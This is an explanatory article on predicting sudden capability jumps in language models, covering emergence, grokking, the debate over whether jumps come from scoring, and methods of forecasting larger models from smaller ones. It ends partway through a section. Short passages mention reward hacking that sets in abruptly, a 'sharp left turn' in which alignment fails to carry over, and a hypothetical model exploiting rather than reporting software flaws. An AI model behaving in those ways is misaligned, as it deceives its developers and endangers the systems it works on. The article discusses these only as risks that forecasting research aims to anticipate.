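# Predicting sharp capability jumps in AI systems from earlier ones

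## What a sharp capability jump is and what a forecast of one must say

A sharp capability jump is a rise in an AI system's performance on a task from near zero to a substantial level over a small change in the model's size, training time or training loss (a measure of prediction error). Most of the known cases come from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and involve tasks such as arithmetic, exam questions and programming. Researchers study past jumps partly because they hope to forecast later ones. A developer who knows that an ability is coming can prepare tests for it, tighten security or delay a release, rather than possibly learning about the ability from users.

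### How training gives a model its abilities

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Large models have billions or trillions of them, all random at the start of training. During training, the model processes text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Nobody writes rules of grammar or arithmetic into the model. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explain that programmers specify how the model learns from data and discover only afterwards what it can do.

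The training loss, the score that this process drives down, is the average of −ln *p* over all the tokens in a body of text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model scores 0 on a token if it gave that token a probability of 1, 0.69 if it gave it 1/2, and 4.6 if it gave it 1/100, so lower is better. The training loss is also called log-perplexity. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed it as a common yardstick for AI companies, including OpenAI, where he is chief scientist.

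Next-token training on a large corpus produces a base model, which can continue a text but is not yet an assistant. In post-training, developers train the base model further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to produce outputs that earn rewards. Pachocki thinks these methods mostly harness intelligence that next-token prediction has already created. Even so, a base model and the product a company makes from it can behave very differently, so a forecast has to specify which one it is about.

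A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one moment of its training. Researchers can test a series of checkpoints to find when in the run something changed, to within the interval between two checkpoints. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a run, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data. Repeating a run with several seeds shows whether a jump occurs regularly or happened by chance in one run.

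### Three axes on which a jump can appear

**Model size or compute.** A researcher can compare finished models that differ in number of parameters or in compute, the amount of calculation used to train them. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of three-digit addition in OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters gave the right sum less than 1% of the time, the 13-billion-parameter model 8% of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter model 80% of the time. OpenAI trained no GPT-3 model between the last two sizes, so how steeply accuracy rose within that thirteenfold gap is unknown.

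*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the standard definition for such cases. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph against scale, performance stays close to random guessing up to some threshold and then rises well above chance. Wei and colleagues add that nobody could have predicted such an ability simply by extending the smaller models' curve. CSET notes that the one-line definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the paper's argument depends on both. The term "sharp capability jump" refers to a sudden change, whether or not a better method could have predicted it. Researchers dispute how much of the suddenness comes from all-or-nothing scoring, and the 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* raises the question of whether an ability that improves smoothly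 on a finer measure should count as emergent at all.

The threshold also differs between model families. Wei and colleagues report that performance on a set of arithmetic problems jumps at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and at 68 billion for Google's LaMDA. They also list 14 tasks on which PaLM, a later Google model, beat chance with 62 billion parameters, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. They suspect that better data and changes in architecture explain PaLM's advantage, but nobody has run the expensive experiment that would separate the causes.

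**Time within one training run.** A jump can also appear between two checkpoints of a single model. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on half of all the possible equations in division modulo 97, a kind of clock arithmetic with 97 hours, and tested it on the other half. The network had memorised its training examples almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. On the unseen equations, it made very little progress before step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. This late, sudden change from memorising training examples to solving new ones is called grokking. This example is extreme because Power and colleagues left out weight decay, a pressure towards small parameters that speeds up generalisation, to show how late the change can come.

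Full-size language models also show an early jump, when induction heads form. An attention head is a component through which a model draws on earlier parts of a text. An induction head is an attention head that finds a previous occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. After "Mrs Dursley" has appeared in a passage, an induction head makes "Dursley" a likelier continuation the next time "Mrs" appears. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 models through training and found that these heads form abruptly, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text. Loss was lower at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th, and this difference grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4, then stayed there. Some predictions got worse. In the opening of the first Harry Potter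 book, the models gave "Potter" a lower probability at the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because they now gave "Dursley" a higher one. The timing is less certain for the large models, for which Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 checkpoints.

**Successive released models.** Users encounter jumps on this axis, which is the hardest to interpret. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, felt that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had crossed an "invisible capability line" in late 2025, beyond which many harder coding problems suddenly became solvable. This is an experienced user's impression, not a measurement. Even with a measurement, the cause would be hard to isolate, because companies change many things between releases. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the shift to "reasoning" models brought heavier reinforcement learning, more computation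 per answer and written-out intermediate reasoning within the same few months.

A jump between releases may involve little change to the base model. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz observes from losses OpenAI has since published that GPT-5.2 differed little in next-token training from GPT-4, which was almost three years older. He attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two to post-training and the move to reasoning models. If he is right, someone who watched only the base models would have had little reason to expect the change Willison noticed.

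### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

Ganguli and colleagues, then at the AI company Anthropic, stated the forecasting problem early and clearly. A language model's loss falls as a power law with compute, data and size, which is a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes. This pattern holds over several orders of magnitude, so a developer can estimate a model's loss before paying to train it. But performance on a specific task may stay flat over the same range and then rise sharply. Besides addition, they cite DeepMind's Gopher on a broad exam-style test where guessing earns 25%. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, while the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%. Their third example is considerably weaker. When a Google model doubled in size, its rate of writing working computer programs rose from 6% to 13%.

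They compare the situation to weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a single day. Any one task is a tiny part of everything the model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while the average barely moves. As a made-up example, suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and the probability the model gives the right answer rises from 0.001 to 0.9. The loss on that token drops from 6.9 to 0.1, but the average loss drops by only about 0.00007, which is too little to notice on a graph. The formation of induction heads is unusual because it affects so many tokens that Olsson and colleagues could see it as a bump in the loss curve.

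Ganguli and colleagues also showed that an ability can go unnoticed because nobody has tested for it. They gave language models short descriptions of criminal defendants from Florida and asked which ones would reoffend, a use they oppose. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was not developed to predict crime, but it was right 63% of the time, against 66% for COMPAS, a risk-scoring algorithm built for that purpose. When the description included race, the model wrongly flagged Black defendants 2.21 times as often as white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS.

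In their account, the predictability of loss drives investment, because a company can calculate what a given improvement will cost. What remains unpredictable makes it hard to anticipate what happens once the model is in use.

### Four questions for a forecast

A full forecast covers whether a jump will happen, in which ability, when, and what the changed model will tend to do.

Failure at one scale is poor evidence that a jump will never happen. Even at 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the architectural changes they had proposed. Wei and colleagues consider the tasks that current models fail to be the prime candidates for future jumps, but they allow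 that some abilities may never appear.

Naming the ability is hard because a forecaster can only name what somebody has thought to measure. OpenAI recently published figures for 13 models, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, responded that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (quoted by Mowshowitz in *Don't Worry About the Vase*).

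A forecast can give the time of a jump as a parameter count, a training step or a calendar date, and converting one into another takes further assumptions. The timing can be predicted in very simple settings. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the time until an induction head appears in a minimal model grows with the square of the input length. But timing can be very sensitive to the set-up. In one of the tasks that Power and colleagues studied, removing 1% of the training data increased the median time until the ability appeared by 40 to 50%. Some researchers look inside the network for a precursor, a measurable change that comes before the ability does. A precursor is useful if it gives enough lead time (the steps, compute or days between the warning and the jump) and few false alarms (warnings in runs where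 the ability never arrives).

How the changed model will tend to behave is a question about alignment, which is the match between a model's behaviour and aims and what its developers and users intend, including in situations unlike its training. Ability and behaviour need not change together. The models that Ganguli and colleagues tested produced more toxic text as they grew, but the increase was smooth, unlike the leap in addition. Some writers on AI safety fear a "sharp left turn", in which abilities carry over to new situations but alignment does not.

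Suppose a company has trained several models of increasing size, and none of them can find exploitable flaws in unfamiliar software. In January, one of its forecasters writes that a model in this family will soon go from finding almost no flaws to finding most of them. The company begins a larger training run in March and tests a checkpoint every month. In June the model finds 2% of the flaws in a standard set of programs, and in July it finds 70%. The forecaster correctly predicted the jump and the ability involved, but "soon" didn't help the company decide whether to lock down its servers in April or in July. The forecaster also didn't predict whether the model would report or exploit a flaw it came across during an unrelated job.

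The June safety tests are now of doubtful value. A model that cannot find security holes gets the same result as one that finds them but does not exploit them, and only the second model's restraint would be a reason to trust the July model. Ganguli and colleagues warned that harmful abilities entirely absent from smaller models may appear at scale. Olsson and colleagues make a similar point about training, and note that reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way the developers did not intend, can also set in abruptly. CSET worries that a sudden dangerous ability may leave no time for countermeasures.

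A developer's tests of the finished model may also miss abilities that users later discover. CSET points out that asking a model to think step by step can make it much better at mathematics with no further training.

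## Checking whether a jump is real or made by the measure

Before forecasting from a past jump, a researcher must check whether the model changed abruptly or only its score did. Many tests give no credit for a nearly correct answer, so a model can improve for a long time while its score barely changes, then seem to acquire the ability all at once. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that this kind of scoring explains many of the jumps reported by Wei and colleagues, among others.

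### How an all-or-nothing score produces a jump

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
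| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

A model that goes from five mistakes per answer to two gains only 11 percentage points, but removing nearly all of the remaining mistakes adds another 80.

Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to training loss. They assume that the loss on each answer token falls smoothly as models grow. The chance of getting one token right is e^(−loss), and the chance of getting *L* tokens right is e^(−*L* × loss). Both chances rise smoothly, but the longer the answer, the later and steeper the rise looks on the usual graph. They admit that real mistakes are not independent. In a sum, for example, one wrong carry can spoil several digits.

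On a multiple-choice test, a model earns the point if it gives the right option a higher probability than any other. With two options, raising the right option's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score on that question from zero to one. If the model is almost evenly split on many questions, a small change in its probabilities can flip many of those scores at once.

Small tests make both effects worse. The model in the top row of the table answers about one question in 1,000 correctly. On a test of 100 questions, it would get every question wrong about nine times out of ten and appear to have no ability.

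### What became smooth

Schaeffer and colleagues ran their main experiment on the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to the public, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. When only a perfect answer counted, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped at the largest size. The researchers then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to reach the right answer. On this score the models improved smoothly with size. When the researchers went back to counting only perfect answers but used many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts.

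"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, because most of the models with reported jumps were closed to outside queries. Over 92% of the jumps that Wei et al. had listed on BIG-Bench appeared under two scores, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. Outputs from Google's LaMDA models were available, and their multiple-choice jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities a model gives and the true answer. The researchers also created jumps on purpose, by training small networks to compress and rebuild photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but when the researchers counted only the photographs rebuilt to within a fixed error, the same networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly.

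The arithmetic result is the most direct evidence, although the "smooth" line runs through only four points, with a 26-fold gap in model size between the last two. The BIG-Bench analysis is weaker. The 92% share is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all the results used those two scores. The team's numerical test for a jump was also very strict, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get 8.5 on it, and the team required more than 100. Schaeffer and colleagues say they have shown only that some reported jumps come from the analysis, not that jumps are impossible.

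### Whole answers, hindsight and tasks with many steps

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei (2023) replied that people often need the whole answer to be right. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and any credit for 37 would be arbitrary. CSET agrees that a model that can almost do a task is not much more useful than one that can't do it at all, and adds that Schaeffer and colleagues never disputed this. The two positions are compatible because accuracy on whole answers can jump while the underlying skill grows gradually. This helps a forecaster who knows how to measure the skill.

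It is hard to know in advance which score will show smooth progress. CSET points out that researchers devised the smooth scores only after they had seen the jumps. With hindsight, someone can try several scores and keep the one that gives a smooth curve. In 2023, Wei had seen no substantial evidence that a smooth score could predict exact-match results. He and his colleagues had noticed that the loss on correct answers was already falling in small models whose accuracy was still at chance, but they could not use this to make a forecast.

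A partial-credit score may also reward an answer that is far from correct. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* gives the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724, where the answer 2724 differs by only one token but is off by 7,000.

Some jumps remain even when answers get partial credit. Wei's best example is a task of rewriting text in the phonetic alphabet, where the loss curve itself bends sharply at a certain model size. Defenders of emergence also cite French-to-English translation under a score called BLEU, which counts the runs of words that a model's translation shares with a human one. This example is less convincing, because BLEU drops to zero when no run of four words matches, and Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that it can produce jumps by itself. Wei also mentions tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes and then rises sharply. Exact-match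 scoring can't produce that decline from a steady improvement, though it can make the improvement steeper.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, accepts the arithmetic but does not think it makes every jump a mirage. He compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump increases gradually with training, while her chance of clearing the hurdle goes from almost nothing to almost certain over a short period. Many useful tasks, especially ones that need reasoning, are like a row of hurdles, because one wrong step can throw off everything after it. If a task has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it finishes correctly about once in 200 attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds 61% of the time, and at 99.9%, 95%. (A model that notices and repairs its own mistakes will do better than this.)

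On this view, the all-or-nothing score accurately describes the task. A forecaster could still predict the jump by measuring each step separately, but Barak doubts that this is usually possible. People often don't know how to break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts until they have solved it. That would help explain why abilities can be hard to predict even when loss is not.

### Abilities that stay at chance until a certain loss

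Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for jumps that remain under continuous scores. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch on 33 to 500 billion tokens. All the models used the same tokenizer and the same mixture of English and Chinese text, so their losses were directly comparable.

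Across 12 sets of test questions, models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. On eight, performance improved from the start as loss fell. The other four were MMLU (the exam-style test on which Gopher's score had risen steeply), a Chinese equivalent called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On these four, all three large models did no better than guessing until their loss reached about 2.2, and then began to improve. The 28 smaller models stayed close to chance.

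A loss threshold helps explain why thresholds in model size vary. If the amount of training text is fixed, a loss of 2.2 corresponds to one model size, but a smaller model can reach that loss with more text. LLaMA-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute. Du and colleagues attribute this to more training tokens and better data filtering.

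Du and colleagues then re-scored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The probability that the models gave to the right option stayed flat until about the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score, on which lower is better, started improving earlier, but only towards the level of guessing. On a four-option test where each letter is right equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on A scores 1.5, and one that always gives each option a quarter scores 0.75. Neither model has learned anything about the questions, so only a score below 0.75 is a sign of ability. Du and colleagues think the smooth LaMDA curves also show improvement towards guessing, and that only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing, though this depends on their assumption about how Schaeffer and colleagues had scaled the scores.

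In Du and colleagues' results, performance rose gradually once it exceeded chance, so the curve bends rather than jumps. The bend is still hard to forecast, because nothing in the flat part of the curve indicates where it will come. Du and colleagues did not re-score GSM8K with a continuous metric, so the bend on that benchmark could still come from scoring only the final answer to problems that take many steps. The loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to their text and tokenizer.

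Later findings are mixed. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. Below a certain proportion of biographies, the model memorised almost none of them, even after training on each fact thousands of times. The sharp change also appeared in the loss on held-out text, which is a continuous measure. The survey also covers Sun and Wang (2025), who found no sharp transition on any of 12 tests across thousands of publicly ranked models. But those models differed in design and training data. If each family jumps at its own size, as GPT-3 and LaMDA did on arithmetic, pooling them would hide the jumps.

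### The form of the question

A jump can also come from the format of a test's questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and confirmed that the jump on MMLU still appears under the Brier score. MMLU normally gives the model four lettered options to pick from. In the "cloze" version, the model sees no list, and its answer is whichever option it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Accuracy on this version rose much more smoothly with compute.

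They also gave older models some practice on multiple-choice questions from other tests. Without practice, MMLU scores rose above chance at around 10²² operations of training compute, about the amount used to train the 6.9-billion-parameter model in the open Pythia family. After 64,000 practice examples, scores rose above chance at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly the compute of the 410-million-parameter Pythia. Much of the original jump therefore probably came from learning to handle lettered options rather than the subjects themselves. The same may be true of the MMLU and C-Eval thresholds that Du and colleagues found, since their continuous scores also used the lettered format.

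The test format can also change when a jump appears to happen within a single training run. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026), a model became competent at completing factual statements at step 70,000, at multiple-choice questions at step 99,000, and at negated multiple-choice questions only at step 868,000.

### How to test a reported jump

The invented company's model found 2% of the flaws in a set of programs in June and 70% in July. Its researchers could start by re-scoring every monthly checkpoint with partial credit, for example a point each for naming the right file, the right function and the right error. If this score had been rising steadily since April, the skill was growing gradually, and they can try extrapolating the score to the next model. If it stayed at the level of guessing and then jumped, all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the jump. They should decide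 how to award partial credit to the next model before training it, so that they cannot pick a method to fit the result.

Next, the researchers could enlarge the test. With only 50 programs, the lowest score above zero is 2%. If the April model, which seemed to find nothing, finds a few flaws in several thousand programs, the flat part of the curve was at least partly due to the small test. If it still finds none, the result puts an upper bound on its success rate but doesn't prove that the rate is zero. Failing on all of 1,000 programs, for instance, is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. Repeated attempts at the same programs can also reveal rare successes.

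Reading individual answers may show that the June model found many of the flaws but reported them in a format that the marking software rejected, in which case the jump was in following instructions. It may also show that nearly all the July successes involve one type of flaw, so the new ability is narrower than 70% suggests. The researchers can also rephrase the task or give the June model a little practice on similar tasks. If it then does nearly as well as the July model, it already had most of the skill in June and the original test didn't show it.

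The last check is to repeat the training with different seeds. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin et al., 2025) found that changing only the seed can make a task's curve look smooth or abrupt, even when the score is a continuous loss. If only some runs jump, researchers should estimate what share of them gain the ability rather than rely on one curve. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) used ten seeds for each of five Pythia sizes, but the largest had only 410 million parameters. Each seed adds the cost of a full training run, so a company would probably have to do this check on models smaller than its biggest.

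## Forecasting from smaller models to larger ones

Even after establishing that a past jump was real, a forecaster still has to predict one in a model that nobody has trained yet. The usual approach is to train a series of small models of increasing size, fit a curve to their scores and extend it to the planned size. This works well for training loss. *Universal scaling law* (2026) describes a forecast that extrapolated about 130-fold in compute and came within 0.3% of a Microsoft model's final loss. But if none of the small models has the ability being forecast, their scores are all close to chance, and very different curves fit them equally well.

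### An S-curve fitted near chance

Researchers often describe accuracy with an S-curve, which starts flat, rises and levels off. Let *x* be the base-10 logarithm of training compute. The curve 1/(1 + e^(−*k*(*x* − *m*))) gives the fraction of the distance from chance to a perfect score that a model has covered, where *k* is the steepness and *m* is the midpoint, the value of *x* at which the fraction is one half. Suppose a company's largest model so far used 10²² operations, so *x* = 22, and has covered 0.8% of that distance. A curve with steepness 4 and midpoint 23.2 fits this result. So does one with steepness 2.4 and midpoint 24, because *k*(*x* − *m*) is −4.8 in both cases.

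| Training compute (operations) | Steepness 4, midpoint 23.2 | Steepness 2.4, midpoint 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 0.02% | 0.07% |
| 3 × 10²¹ | 0.1% | 0.23% |
| 10²² | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 10²³ | 31% | 8% |
| 10²⁴ | 96% | 50% |

The midpoints are 0.8 apart on the logarithmic scale, which is a factor of about 6.3 in compute. If the company's next model will use 10²³ operations, one curve predicts 31% and the other predicts 8%.

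Testing smaller models could in principle show which curve is right. At 3 × 10²¹ operations, the flatter curve gives a score more than twice as high as the other. But on 1,000 questions that a model can't get right by guessing, that means two or three correct answers instead of one, which could easily be luck. On 10,000 such questions, it means about 23 correct answers instead of 10, which is probably enough to tell the curves apart. On a four-option multiple-choice test, guessing adds so much noise that the company would need around 760,000 questions for the gap to be even twice the typical sampling error.

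Real forecasts go wrong in this way. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) fitted an S-curve to the scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The curve predicted a score of almost 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which actually scored 12%.

### Sampling until an answer is right

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) suspected that many small models that score zero do succeed, but very rarely. Their method, PassUntil, has a model answer the same question repeatedly until an answer passes an automatic check. If the first correct answer comes on the 20,000th attempt, the estimated success rate is 1 in 20,000. They gave up on a question after about 100,000 attempts.

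To extend the trend, they assumed that the loss on every token of a correct answer falls towards zero as the same power of model size *N*. This gives a success rate of e^(−*c*/*N*^α), where *c* and α are fitted constants. Plotting the logarithm of −log(success rate) against the logarithm of *N* then gives a straight line.

To test the formula, they trained two series of models on different mixtures of code and text. They fitted it to models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the success rate of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. One version used a single curve for the whole test. Another used a separate curve for each question, because a small model may already solve the easy questions but almost never the hard ones. Where even 100,000 attempts were too few to measure the success rate, they estimated it from the model's loss on the reference answer.

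| Test | Actual success rate | Forecast, one curve | Forecast, a curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (HumanEval), first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| Programming (HumanEval), second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Reasoning about dates, second series | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Naming films from emoji, second series | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

Hu and colleagues highlight an error of 0.05%, the smallest of the four (first row). On the emoji task, the same version of the method gave a forecast that was 19% too high. The forecasts also covered only a small increase in scale. The target model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest model in the fit and proportionally more training text, so it used about 2.6 times the compute. It still failed 94% of the programming problems. The experiment is good evidence that tiny success rates grow in a regular way, but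 Hu and colleagues did not forecast a jump to substantial performance.

PassUntil does not work on multiple-choice tests, where a guess is often right. It can also be expensive. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattack test costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model. At that price, 100,000 attempts would cost at least $300 million, though small models are much cheaper to run.

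Some abilities grew faster than the formula allows. Hu and colleagues tested their models on eight tasks that required learning an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five of these, growth sped up as the models got larger. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded, so the shape of the curve was unclear. A long chain of reasoning steps would not explain the acceleration, because the hardest step would eventually limit the model's improvement. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms for one task, and that its success depends on whichever works best. A mechanism that is nearly useless in small models but improves quickly could overtake the one the forecaster measured. A two-mechanism curve fits the results better, but it also has more adjustable numbers, and Hu and colleagues call their own check of this explanation superficial.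 If they are right, forecasters may be unable to predict later growth even from a precise early trend.

### Fine-tuning the small models

Another approach is to help the weak models until they succeed, then work out what would happen without the help. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, provided the help through fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples of the task. They found that fine-tuned models rise above chance at a higher training loss, while they are still weaker overall. The more examples the models train on, the earlier the rise begins. Their forecast uses this shift:

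1. Take checkpoints of a small model and record the training loss of each.
2. Fine-tune every checkpoint on several different amounts of task data, and test the results.
3. Find the loss at which accuracy leaves chance for each amount of data.
4. Fit a curve to the way this threshold moves, and extend it down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

In their equations, accuracy stays at a floor *B* until the loss *L* drops below a threshold *E*, then rises linearly as the loss falls further: accuracy = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*. With *D* fine-tuning examples, the threshold is *E* = *k*(log *D*)^α + *C*. They fit all the constants together and also compute a range of plausible thresholds.

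Snell and colleagues used checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model to make forecasts, and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions to check them. They tested MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical. All four forecasts came within 0.1 of the true threshold, measured in training loss. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early they could have made a successful forecast. On MMLU, the first model to cross the threshold had used 4.3 times as much compute as the best model in the fit. The ratio was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA. The GSM8K figure is slightly too high, since a later forecast, made with more compute, narrowly missed.

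An error of 0.1 in loss can also mean a large error in model size. Snell and colleagues tried their method on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems of which the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 solved only 0.16%. They forecast that the rise would start when the loss was about 0.15 lower, which would take around 325 billion parameters, with a plausible range of 250 to 500 billion. No LLaMA 2 model of that size exists to check the forecast against.

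The method forecasts where the rise begins, but was not designed to predict how steep it will be. Nobody knows exactly why it works. Fine-tuning might speed up a change inside the network, or it might bring out an ability that is already there. Given what Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found, some of the shift on MMLU could come from practice with lettered options. Snell and colleagues expect fine-tuning to help less with tasks that combine many skills, such as those given to AI agents, which carry out a series of actions on their own.

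### Giving hints during the test

Van Adrichem and colleagues give a model hints during the test without changing its parameters. The hint can be the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden. In a third method, a stronger "teacher" model is given the solution and influences the choice of each token. Models that score almost nothing without hints improve smoothly as the hints get larger, and a larger hint has much the same effect as more training compute.

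A single S-curve models the score as a function of compute and hint level. Each variable has its own coefficient inside the exponential, and the curve has an adjustable floor and ceiling. Setting the hint level to zero gives the forecast for the original test. Small models' scores with hints help determine how steep the curve is, which their scores without hints barely constrain.

Their best result comes from Delphi, an open series of models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. They used the teacher method on models with up to 10²⁰ operations to predict the GSM8K accuracy of the largest model, which had a thousand times more training compute, and came within 3 percentage points of the actual 25.9%. An ordinary S-curve gave a prediction 13 points too low, and was still 12 points too low when the fit included models up to 10²². Over all the families and tests in their main comparison,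 hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

Much of this accuracy depended on repeated training runs. Van Adrichem and colleagues had three training runs, each with a different seed, for every Delphi size except the largest. With a single seed per size, the teacher method's average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. Without a teacher, forecasts on Delphi were too low when words were hidden and too high when the first part was shown, so averaging the two worked partly because their errors cancelled. The teacher method did poorly on the post-trained families, where the only convenient teachers were models from the same family. All the methods need worked solutions. Delphi was the only one of the five families designed for this kind of study.

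### Separating easy questions from hard ones

Average performance can stay flat as models grow because opposing trends on easy and hard questions cancel out. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on multiple-choice tasks where performance was known to jump, and sorted the questions by how well the weaker models did on them. With scale, performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while performance on the easiest rose, fell and then rose again. The two trends roughly offset each other at first, and the average began to rise sharply at about the point where performance on the easiest questions started its second rise.

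One of the hard MMLU questions asks which way heat *doesn't* flow under the second law of thermodynamics. On average, the weaker models gave the right option, "cold to hot without external energy", a probability of 18%, the lowest of the four. They gave 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the "doesn't". A somewhat better model may know more physics but still overlook the negation, making it more confident in the wrong answer. For the easy questions, Wu and Lo point to double descent, a pattern in which a network's error on new examples falls, rises and falls again as the network grows.

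Wu and Lo's forecasting method, Slice-and-Sandwich, splits the questions into easy, medium and hard groups. It fits one curve to the easy group and another to the hard group, using only models below the jump, then extends both curves and averages them. The curves use a continuous score based on the probability of the right option, which is converted back to accuracy using data from the weaker models. Wu and Lo tested the method on MMLU, arithmetic and questions in Persian. It anticipated the rise on MMLU, which an ordinary S-curve failed to do. On arithmetic, the S-curve did reasonably well but missed the acceleration. The MMLU forecast seems to start from models with up to about 3 × 10²² operations and extend to 10²⁴, about thirty times as many.

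Wu and Lo used considerable hindsight. They located the jump by looking at the full graph, including the models they were going to predict, and chose the types of curve after seeing the shapes. For the easy questions they used a fifth-degree polynomial, which can turn up to four times and soon rises or falls steeply outside the data, so it will forecast a dramatic change almost anywhere. The work gives a plausible reason why some scores stay flat, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted the jump.

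### Predicting from many public models

Few people can afford to train a series of models of increasing size. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used models that companies had already released. These models differ too much for compute alone to predict their scores. Ruan and colleagues proposed that model families differ mainly in how efficiently they turn compute into a few general abilities. If so, two models with the same general abilities should do about equally well on a new task.

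They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They used principal component analysis, which summarises many related scores with a few numbers, and found that three numbers accounted for about 97% of the variation. The first, roughly an overall average, accounted for nearly 80%. They then fitted an S-curve that predicts a model's score on the target task from its three numbers.

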